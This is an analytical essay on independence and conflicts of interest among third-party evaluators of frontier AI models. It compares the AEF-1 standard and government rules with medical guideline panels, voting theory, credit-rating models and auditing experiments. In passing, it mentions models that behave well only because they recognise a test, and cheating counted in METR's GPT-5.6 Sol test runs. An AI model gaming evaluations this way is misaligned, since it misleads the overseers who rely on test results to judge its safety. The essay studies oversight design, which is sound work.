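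Clause 2.4 contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and an honest evaluator in the brother's position would have to declare most of them. But a general duty relies on people to recognise their own conflicts, which they are often bad at. A specific question about job offers is harder to overlook.

**Past jobs and job offers.** The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, whose authors must declare interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples from real evaluations:

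- One member of METR's team for the October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to the company's safety document for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR assessment that covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist for that assessment did not mention the earlier job.

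The first example is the most serious, because a person who wants a job already has a reason to please the employer. Still, "No" was the correct answer to the question on the form, and METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. Its policy requires this for a conflict it has not removed. The standard failed more narrowly, by letting the evaluator give a reassuring answer on the checklist while the relevant fact appeared elsewhere. The employment question also would not have made the person step aside.

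Whether a look-back period would have covered the other two depends on its length. OpenAI published the GPT-4o document in August 2024, and the Transluce report was an early use of AEF-1, so at least 16 months probably separate them. If Hewitt's consulting ended around August 2024, the *PNAS* rule would have covered it, but NICE's standard 12-month period would not. The post that Bak-Coleman cites for Cunningham's move dates from September 2025, and the METR assessment came out in May 2026. NICE's period would cover that gap, but AHA/ACC's six-month period might not.

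A look-back rule can require evaluators to disclose past work for developers without excluding anyone. Many of the few hundred people who can do these evaluations have been employed by a developer, and their inside knowledge is useful. Asking about jobs at developers in the past four years and about current job talks would add a few lines to the form, and I see no good argument for leaving these questions out.

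Clause 2.2 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not mention the developer's competitors. Bak-Coleman notes that, under this wording, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa. In medicine, the NICE and AHA/ACC rules close this gap by treating a tie to a competing product as relevant.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement on that basis. He adds that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority investor may have very little. The case shows that the gap can arise in practice, but it gives no evidence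 that the gap has distorted a finding. The forum could easily write an explicit ban on control by a developer's competitors, since it already accepts the principle for the developer itself.

**Family, friends and colleagues.** AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependant, so it would not cover the sister in Bak-Coleman's story, a parent or a close friend. AHA/ACC's household rule has a similar gap, which NICE's wider definition closes. The case for a wide definition is stronger in AI evaluation because the field is small and the same people hold roles at several organisations. For instance, Bak-Coleman's first post notes that Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

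Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure to please a developer for the sake of future access. He is right, but no conflict policy could remove that pressure. The forum's September letter tries to address it by asking companies to protect embedded evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and by calling for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Evaluators cannot enforce these requests to the companies unless a contract or law makes them binding.

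AEF-1 does not require an evaluator to disclose that its donors own shares in AI companies. METR names many of its funders but does not list their investments. Transluce reports only the percentages of its funding that come from developers and their current employees, which would exclude a donor who has a large holding in Anthropic but has never worked there. Full disclosure would be difficult because an evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could at least ask those who supply a large part of its budget.

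### What governments require

Public rules matter because the standards above bind only those who choose to adopt them. So far, most governments leave the assessment to the developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some of those offer self-assessment as an alternative.

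Where the rules call for outside reviewers, the idea often comes from another field. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants financial institutions to have qualified external parties review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Dubai's financial centre has a detailed scheme, based on the powers of its data protection commissioner, for accrediting bodies that certify AI systems. Neither was designed to test whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

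Developers can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories whose models may pose systemic risks to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate them, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the developer looked early for an evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

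To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models, and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The developer appoints them. These rules leave much undefined, including what access counts as adequate. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

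The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The developer neither picks the evaluator nor controls the terms of these evaluations. Draft rules from early 2026 would give evaluators access to model weights, the computers that run the model, and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, welcomed the draft because testing through an ordinary customer connection can miss serious risks. If the final rules keep these terms, the Commission's evaluators will have by law roughly the same access that the forum's letter asks companies to grant voluntarily.

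American rules are more scattered, and many are still proposals. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. California's framework for independent verification organisations gives a public authority a say in who counts as an evaluator, a decision developers usually make alone. This solves only part of the problem if developers can still choose the most lenient of the approved verifiers. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

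Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make testing compulsory for the most advanced AI systems, through a programme at the Department of Energy. So far, the White House has obtained a pledge from companies including Anthropic, under its Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

**ISO/IEC 42006**, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures for developing and using AI responsibly. It incorporates the established rules for professional certifiers, including rules on impartiality. The certificate concerns how a company is run, so it can't replace a judgment about what a particular model can do.

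### How the AI rules compare with the medical ones

| | Guideline panels | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A mix of specialists, methodologists and patients | Technical expertise in the risk |
| Conflicts | Past and current ties, often including ties to competitors | Mostly current jobs and holdings, plus the organisation's funding |
| Decisions | Consensus, with a vote as the fallback at WHO | No voting rule |
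| Public record | Members' interests and how the panel handled them | Access, funding, conflicts and redactions |

The AI rules are stronger than the medical rules on the independence of the organisation. Medical rules have little need for clauses about retaliation or redaction, since guideline panels mostly judge published trials. The AI rules are weaker on the people who do the work. None of the AI policies requires a role like that of the patient on a guideline panel, although decisions about how much risk to accept affect the public much as they affect patients.

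The lack of a voting rule is understandable for a body like METR, whose staff write a report together and can keep arguing until they agree on the wording. It will be harder to defend when several organisations issue a joint verdict. Someone will then have to decide whether each organisation gets one vote, how large a majority is needed, and whether an evaluator that depends on the developer may take part. Medical panels settle these questions before the first meeting, when nobody knows which side the rule will favour.

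The September letter comes closest to setting a rule on dissent. It says companies should allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. This is better in one respect than the Institute of Medicine's standard on differences of opinion, because evaluators who disagree could explain their own views instead of leaving that to the majority. But it is a request to companies, and it gives an individual researcher no right to publish a minority statement when colleagues at the same organisation reach a different verdict.

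## What theory predicts about panels, voting rules and paid evaluators

Evaluators who issue a joint verdict have to settle who may vote and how large a majority they need. The mathematical part of the answer starts with a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that votes between two answers, one of which is correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

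Suppose nine members vote on whether a model is safe enough to release. Each is right 70% of the time, whether the model is in fact safe or dangerous. If *n* is the number of members and *p* is each member's chance of being right, the chance that at least *k* of them are right is

$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{n-i}$$

The term $\binom{n}{i}$ counts the ways to pick *i* members out of *n*. There are 126 ways to pick five members out of nine, so the chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or 17.2%. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine brings the chance of a correct majority to 90.1%. Nine members who are each right 70% of the time therefore do as well together as one expert who is right 90% of the time. When the model is dangerous, each member mistakenly votes to release it 30% of the time, and the majority passes it 9.9% of the time.

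The theorem only applies to questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) accepts that values may help determine the right answer, but warns that in politics the question is often ambiguous. "Safe enough" is ambiguous until someone says how much risk is acceptable, so a panel would do better to vote on whether a model exceeds a stated level of risk.

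### How large a majority to require

| Votes needed to pass | Safe model passes | Dangerous model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 73.0% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 46.3% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 0.002% |

Requiring more votes to pass a model lets fewer dangerous models through but blocks more safe ones. Moving from five votes to six prevents about three quarters of the false passes, but it raises the share of safe models blocked from 10% to 27%. A unanimity rule almost never lets a dangerous model through, but it also blocks nearly all safe models.

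The best rule depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false alarm. Suppose half the models are dangerous. If the vote is five to four, the four votes against cancel four of the votes in favour and leave one, so the odds that the model is safe are 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. Passing it is a mistake if a false pass does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A six-to-three vote leaves three votes in favour, which raises the odds to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. At seven to two they are 69 to 1. Six of nine is therefore the best rule if a false pass is between 2.3 and 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and seven of nine is best from there up to 69 times. Unanimity is best only if a false pass is more than about 377 times as bad.

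These figures also depend on how common dangerous models are. If one model in ten is dangerous, the figures are all nine times higher, and a simple majority remains the best rule until a false pass is 21 times as bad as a false fail. WHO's two-thirds fallback would require six votes on this panel, and the heart organisations' 75% rule would require seven. A panel can't defend its choice of threshold without some estimate of the harm from each kind of error.

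### When members make the same mistakes

Condorcet's assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but they may still have read the same misleading test report or learned their methods from the same teachers.

Suppose nine panel members are each right 70% of the time. If they all share one judgment in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right in 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 90.1% of cases, or 84.1%, which is about as accurate as five fully independent members. Adding members can't raise this above 91%, because a larger panel is no more accurate in the cases where everyone shares one judgment.

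Supermajority rules lose more protection than this fall in accuracy suggests. For 9% of dangerous models, all nine members now make the same mistake, and those models pass under any voting rule. When members were assumed to judge independently, a unanimity rule passed only 0.002% of dangerous models, so most of its apparent protection came from that assumption. Conflicts of interest can increase false passes further, because they push all members in the same direction. If the shared judgment is always "safe", perhaps because every member hopes to work for the developer, a simple majority passes 36.9% of dangerous models and even unanimity passes 30%.

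Shared error also changes how outsiders should read a vote. In the first version of the example, where the shared judgment is right 70% of the time and half the models are dangerous, a nine-to-nothing vote for release is wrong 27% of the time. An eight-to-one vote is wrong less than 0.3% of the time, because the lone dissent shows that the members were judging separately. The gap is this large because the members in the example share either everything or nothing, while real panels fall in between. *When Consensus Acquits* applies similar reasoning to courts that someone may have captured. An honest court and a captured one look most alike when every judge votes to convict, so the best rule acquits on a unanimous vote and convicts when there is some dissent. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, as having had such a rule. Even on real panels, a published dissent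 can make the majority's verdict more credible, which is a reason for evaluators to allow minority statements.

All this supports choosing members with varied backgrounds, unless doing so lowers accuracy too much. If excluding everyone with industry experience lowered members' accuracy from 70% to 60%, a majority of nine independent members would be right only 73.3% of the time. That is a bigger loss than members sharing a judgment in 30% of cases would cause. But if the shared judgment always favours the developer, a panel that keeps the insiders passes 36.9% of dangerous models, while the less accurate panel of outsiders passes 26.7%. The case for exclusion therefore depends on how much expertise the panel would lose and how strongly the insiders favour one side, neither of which can be derived from theory.

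**Shared evidence** limits even a varied panel. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, all nine members will read the same reassuring results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under realistic assumptions, even a huge group does only as well as its evidence allows. A second evaluator who designs and runs a different test adds new information, rather than another interpretation of the same results.

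The arithmetic does not include **deliberation**. Members who talk before they vote tend to share their sources, which makes their errors more alike but usually makes each of them better informed. If discussion raised individual accuracy to 80% and caused the members to share one judgment in 30% of cases, the majority would be right 92.6% of the time, up from 90.1% without discussion. Discussion is worthwhile under those assumptions, though it can also spread a bad argument or give a confident speaker too much influence.

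### Voting in turn

A panel whose members vote aloud in turn can lose much of the information they hold, even if they are all rational. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest model. Each member has a private judgment and sees the earlier votes, but not the reasons behind them. The first member votes on private judgment alone. If the second member's judgment disagrees with that vote, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second member decides by tossing a coin.

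An information cascade starts when the first two panel members to vote agree. The third member should then follow them even against private judgment, because the first vote reflected real evidence and the second probably did too. The third vote therefore gives the fourth member no new information, so the fourth member follows too, and so does everyone after that.

On the nine-member panel, 79% of such votes are unanimous, and the majority is right 75.3% of the time, barely more often than one member alone. Together, the members have enough information to be right 90.1% of the time, but the votes don't reveal most of it.

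Predicted accuracy is higher if members care more about the panel's decision than about their own vote. In a model by Ali and Kartik, which Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, members vote on their own judgment until one side leads by two votes, and the majority on a nine-member panel is right 84.0% of the time. Dekel and Piccione showed that members can also rationally ignore earlier votes, which restores the full 90.1%. Theory therefore shows that herding is possible but not inevitable. Votes at the US Food and Drug Administration provide some evidence on how real panels behave.

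Strong experts can make a cascade more likely. If the first speaker is even slightly more accurate than the others, the second should defer, and the panel ends up with one person's judgment. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) quotes a finding by Ottaviani and Sørensen that better experts can worsen herding and leave the decision maker with less information. The Sanhedrin's judges voted in reverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still do. A simultaneous ballot is simpler and works best before discussion, when members haven't yet heard which way the senior people lean.

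Adding a neutral voting option can hide what panel members privately think. Suppose members vote in turn for "safe", "dangerous" or a neutral option halfway between, and the penalty for an answer is the square of its distance from the truth. A member who is right 70% of the time then expects a penalty of 0.30 for choosing a side and 0.25 for staying neutral. The first member therefore stays neutral regardless of the evidence, so the second member learns nothing from that vote, and everyone else stays neutral too. The GRADE grid also has a neutral position, so a panel that fills it in aloud could have this problem. If members instead state a probability, such as a 70% chance that the model is safe, each statement reveals the member's private judgment and no cascade forms.

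All of these models assume that members want to be right, but experts also want to look competent. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) predicts that experts with high reputations who speak late will be especially cautious unless they have strong evidence. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Visser and Swank in which members exchange views privately and then vote. Concern for their reputations leads them to present a united front, which may distort the decision. A panel whose members share this concern may publish few minority statements even when its rules allow them.

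### Voting strategically

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argued in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity can raise the risk of both errors if jurors vote strategically, even though unanimity looks like the safest rule in the nine-member example. Their argument concerns criminal trials, but it applies directly to a panel that must be unanimous before it passes a model.

Under unanimity, a member who privately thinks the model is dangerous can change the result only if the other eight all vote to pass. If those eight are voting honestly, their judgments outweigh one contrary judgment by 377 to 1, so the doubter should assume the model is safe and vote to pass it. But if everyone reasons this way, the votes carry no information. Theory therefore predicts that doubters will vote to pass some of the time, just often enough that none of them could gain by voting differently.

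If half the models are dangerous and members consider both errors equally bad, doubters on the nine-member panel vote to pass about 77% of the time. Under a unanimity rule, the panel then passes 52% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Under simple majority, it would pass 90.1% of safe models and 9.9% of dangerous ones. Enlarging a unanimous panel doesn't solve the problem, because a panel of three would pass 14% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the panel of nine.

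Unanimity lets through fewer dangerous models if members think a false pass is ten times as bad as a false alarm, because doubters are then more willing to block. The nine-member panel passes 0.4% of dangerous models under unanimity, compared with 2.5% under a six-vote rule. But it also passes only 14% of safe models, compared with 73% under the six-vote rule, and unanimity does more total harm even when false passes count ten times as much.

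There are good reasons to doubt that evaluators vote this strategically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable or unwilling to reason this way, that discussion before the vote can reduce the temptation, and that many voters simply want to state what they believe. Evaluators who sign their names to a technical judgment have an extra reason to be sincere. Discussion may not fully solve the problems with unanimity, though. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that the rule seems to encourage discussion less well than some people had thought. Mathematically, a supermajority rule suits a consortium better than unanimity, which also gives any single member a veto.

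### When the company chooses which verdict to publish

A careful voting rule achieves little if a developer can choose which verdicts to publish. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators, each of whom wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, independently of the others. All three catch the danger 51.2% of the time (0.8³). If the developer publishes only the most favourable verdict, a dangerous model gets a clean report the other 48.8% of the time. It would pass 10.4% of the time if the majority decided, and 0.8% of the time if all three had to pass it.

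Selective disclosure can inflate ratings even when no evaluator is biased. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models this effect in credit ratings, where companies that sell bonds and other assets can collect several ratings and disclose the best. Shopping around gains them little when assets are simple, because the ratings are much alike, but it becomes worthwhile for complex assets, whose ratings differ more. The wide spread of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that frontier models are closer to the complex case.

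The independent errors that make a panel accurate therefore also let a developer gain by shopping among evaluators. If three evaluators always made the same mistakes, shopping would not help, and the false pass rate would stay at 20%. Evaluators who make different mistakes protect the public only if someone combines their verdicts or publishes all of them.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) adds evaluators who may misreport their findings. In its model, a rating agency sets a fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it decides to publish. The agency inflates the rating when the fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation. Some investors allow for this, while others trust the ratings. Two agencies can serve the market worse than one even when both are honest, because the seller has more chances to get a rating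 that impresses the trusting investors. Requiring the seller to buy ratings from both agencies removes the problem.

The model supports combining two reforms. Paying the agency in advance, whatever the result, removes its reason to inflate ratings, but the seller could still bury a bad one. Requiring publication of every rating a seller commissions prevents that, although sellers could still shop for ratings through informal conversations before signing a contract. An agency guaranteed its fee also has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues want regulators to check its methods as well.

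Some of this applies only loosely to AI evaluators. METR has no fee to lose, but it still depends on developers for access. Neither credit rating model includes that dependence, and payment in advance would not remove it. In both models, the seller can publish a rating or hide it, but not edit it. A developer with a redaction right could comply with a rule to publish every verdict and still remove the evidence readers need to judge the verdicts.

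## What controlled experiments show about panel membership, auditors and disclosure

Models of credit rating predict that a company that chooses and pays its own auditor will get flattering reports. Researchers can test such predictions in controlled experiments by changing the rules for some people but not others and comparing the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

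Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

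### Paying auditors from a central pool

The researchers worked with the regulator and used all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
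3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later and without warning. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not where it would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay did not change.

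Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When the engineering colleges measured plants in the same group, 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. More honest firms joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of audit readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

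About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner water. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers, since it threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was below 1.5 times the limit. The average effect also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

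Because the plants got the new rules as a package, the experiment can't separate the effects of the parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed that year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can bribe even a well-paid auditor if there are no back-checks. If auditors aren't randomly assigned, they gain from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks, because plants choose whom to hire the next year.

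The scheme cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and back-checkers might start to collude over a longer period.

### Bias that a fixed fee doesn't remove

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat was fabrication, which better incentives can deter. Bias that auditors don't notice in themselves is harder to deal with. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on such bias.

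The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. They read five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

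An eight-point gap is substantial, given that only a line in the instructions differed. These auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. All had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company. The agents advised their own side on the company's value, then gave the experimenter a private estimate. A panel of experts had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned a bonus if their private estimate came within $3 million of that. On average, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, even though slanting a private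 estimate could only cost them money.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'. Linking pay to the sale price, or to the prospect of more work from the client, made no significant difference to the private estimates. This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions.

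In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent had a fixed fee and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. The bias appeared again. Agents who never met their clients were somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only a quarter were.

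These results are compatible with those from Gujarat. Moore and colleagues' agents still worked for a client when their fee was fixed, while the Gujarat scheme also took away the client's choice of auditor and checked the auditor's work. Pollution readings also leave less room for interpretation than company valuations. The experiments with agents apply most directly to evaluators who help a developer strengthen its safeguards and then judge the result, and less well to evaluators who have never taken the developer's side.

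### How disclosure affects the adviser

Many rules for guideline panels and AI evaluators rely on disclosure, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser more biased. Its best-known experiment, described in the trade report *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, divided 146 students into advisers and estimators. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, and earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers could handle the jars for as long as they liked before giving advice. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimator guessed high.

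Advisers exaggerated more when the estimators knew about the conflict than when they didn't, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel a warning gives them moral licence to exaggerate, and that they may also exaggerate strategically because they expect estimators to discount their advice. Moore told the trade report that participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more". *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports further experiments in which the same three researchers tested both explanations.

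The effect on advisers has held up in at least one direct replication. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists a 2019 study by Sah as successful, though Sah found little or no effect on the people who received the advice.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias in different conditions, such as when listeners learn how good past advice was and advisers can build a reputation, or when listeners can punish bad advice. One objection is that the disclosures in these experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Professional norms may also matter, since there is some evidence that disclosure makes advisers less biased in medical settings, where they are expected to put the patient first.

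Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. So reputation may restrain an adviser without making disclosure more useful.

The field studies that Deck and Tracy cite had mixed results. After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors there prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on the average payment from drug companies to doctors, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that required public disclosure, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more. These studies weren't randomised, but they suggest that disclosure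 may discourage small ties while leaving large ones in place.

The coin-jar experiment is a poor model of how a guideline panel uses disclosure. Its estimators could respond to the warning only by discounting the advice, and its advisers couldn't refuse the conflict. At NICE, a declaration can lead to recusal. People may also sell their shares before joining a panel because they would have to disclose them. The experiment is a better guide to AEF-1's checklist, which tells readers about a conflict but doesn't by itself make the evaluator step aside. I would still keep the checklist because hiding a conflict is obviously harmful too, but an evaluator who has disclosed a large shareholding shouldn't then carry on as before.

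### Changing who is on the panel

Several studies are relevant to the Institute of Medicine's advice to mix specialties. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compared two nine-member panels run by the American research institute RAND in 1990 and 1991. One had only chiropractors, while the other also included medical doctors. Members rated possible uses of spinal manipulation for low back pain on a nine-point scale, first alone and then with the rest of their panel. Both panels rated more uses inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel was more willing to approve them.

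Because this comparison had only one panel of each kind, the result could reflect differences between the panels other than specialty. But the pattern recurs in other studies. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tend to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. People whose own work is subject to a performance standard are also more critical of it than other people are. Specialty was the only member characteristic for which the review found much general evidence of an effect.

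In an experiment first reported in 2004, a team led by Rosalind Raine at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine varied panel membership. The team had 135 general practitioners and 42 mental health professionals, in 16 groups, rate three talking therapies and antidepressants as treatments for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. Some groups consisted only of general practitioners, and some received a review of the research. The researchers also asked some groups to assume realistic resources and others ideal ones. Members rated the treatments alone, discussed them with a facilitator and then rated them again.

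The groups' ratings agreed with the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely when the group had received the review, when the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed, and when the group was made up only of general practitioners. The assumption about resources made no difference.

The mixed groups followed the evidence less often than the general practitioners did, which counts against the usual advice. Hutchings and Raine, for example, prefer mixed panels because they can consider a wider range of opinions. The specialists may have favoured treatments from their own field, but one experiment on three conditions can't establish that. The result does suggest that adding specialties won't make a panel more accurate if the new members have a professional stake in the answer.

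*An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement within clinical guideline development groups* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2005) examined how much the members of these 16 groups disagreed. None of the three factors, membership, the research review and the assumption about resources, had a significant effect. A group could therefore be further from the evidence without its members disagreeing more, so close agreement is a poor sign that a panel is right.

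### Private ratings with and without a meeting

Raine's groups used the nominal group technique, in which about ten people give their views privately, discuss where they differ and then give their views privately again (Raine, Sanderson and Black, 2005, *Developing clinical guidelines*). Members of a Delphi survey also give repeated private ratings, and they see how the rest of the group answered, but they never meet. Not meeting prevents a forceful speaker from dominating but makes misunderstandings harder to clear up.

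*A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006) tested the Delphi and nominal group methods on the same treatments and conditions, with 213 general practitioners and mental health professionals in four Delphi groups and four nominal groups. The two methods matched the research evidence about equally well (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.61), but the nominal groups rated cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants more favourably.

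The Delphi groups were much more reliable, with kappa scores of 0.88 and 0.89, compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a score of 1 is perfect agreement. Group size may explain part of this advantage, because Delphi surveys can include more people and Raine and colleagues link the surveys' reliability to larger groups. Members of the nominal groups agreed more closely with one another, but their meeting can't fully explain this because they already did so in the first round, before any discussion.

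Both methods are structured, so this trial doesn't show how either compares with an ordinary committee meeting. The Institute of Medicine's favourable view of formal methods is still the best guide here to that comparison.

Raine and colleagues propose that a panel rate detailed scenarios privately, meet to discuss its disagreements, and then rate the scenarios again. The panel would send a sample of the results to a larger group of similar people to see whether its views were typical. The published guideline would state how strongly members supported each recommendation and how closely they agreed. As of 2005, the researchers hadn't tested whether this works better than existing methods, but each part responds to a weakness they had observed.

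### Applying the experiments to AI evaluation

The experiments above involved doctors, accountants, students and factory auditors, so applying their results to AI evaluators takes some judgment. Private ratings before and after discussion are the easiest practice to adopt, because they cost little and need no new law. A consortium could use them for any joint verdict. Checking the verdict with a larger group would be harder, because few people may be allowed to see the evidence on an unreleased model.

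The findings on specialty also seem likely to apply to AI, since the bias doesn't depend on anything specific to medicine. A panel deciding whether a certain kind of test is good enough evidence of safety should include people who don't make their living from that test. Developers' staff who help write a standard that their employers must meet will probably be more critical of it, as clinicians were of standards for their own work, though their objections may still be correct.

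Back-checks need more adaptation for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later. An AI developer may have altered the model by then, so the back-checker would need access to the exact version that the evaluator tested. Even a perfect repeat wouldn't settle every dispute, because another team could reproduce all of METR's test runs on GPT-5.6 Sol and still count the cheating differently. Back-checkers should therefore report separately on whether the results can be reproduced and whether they support the verdict.

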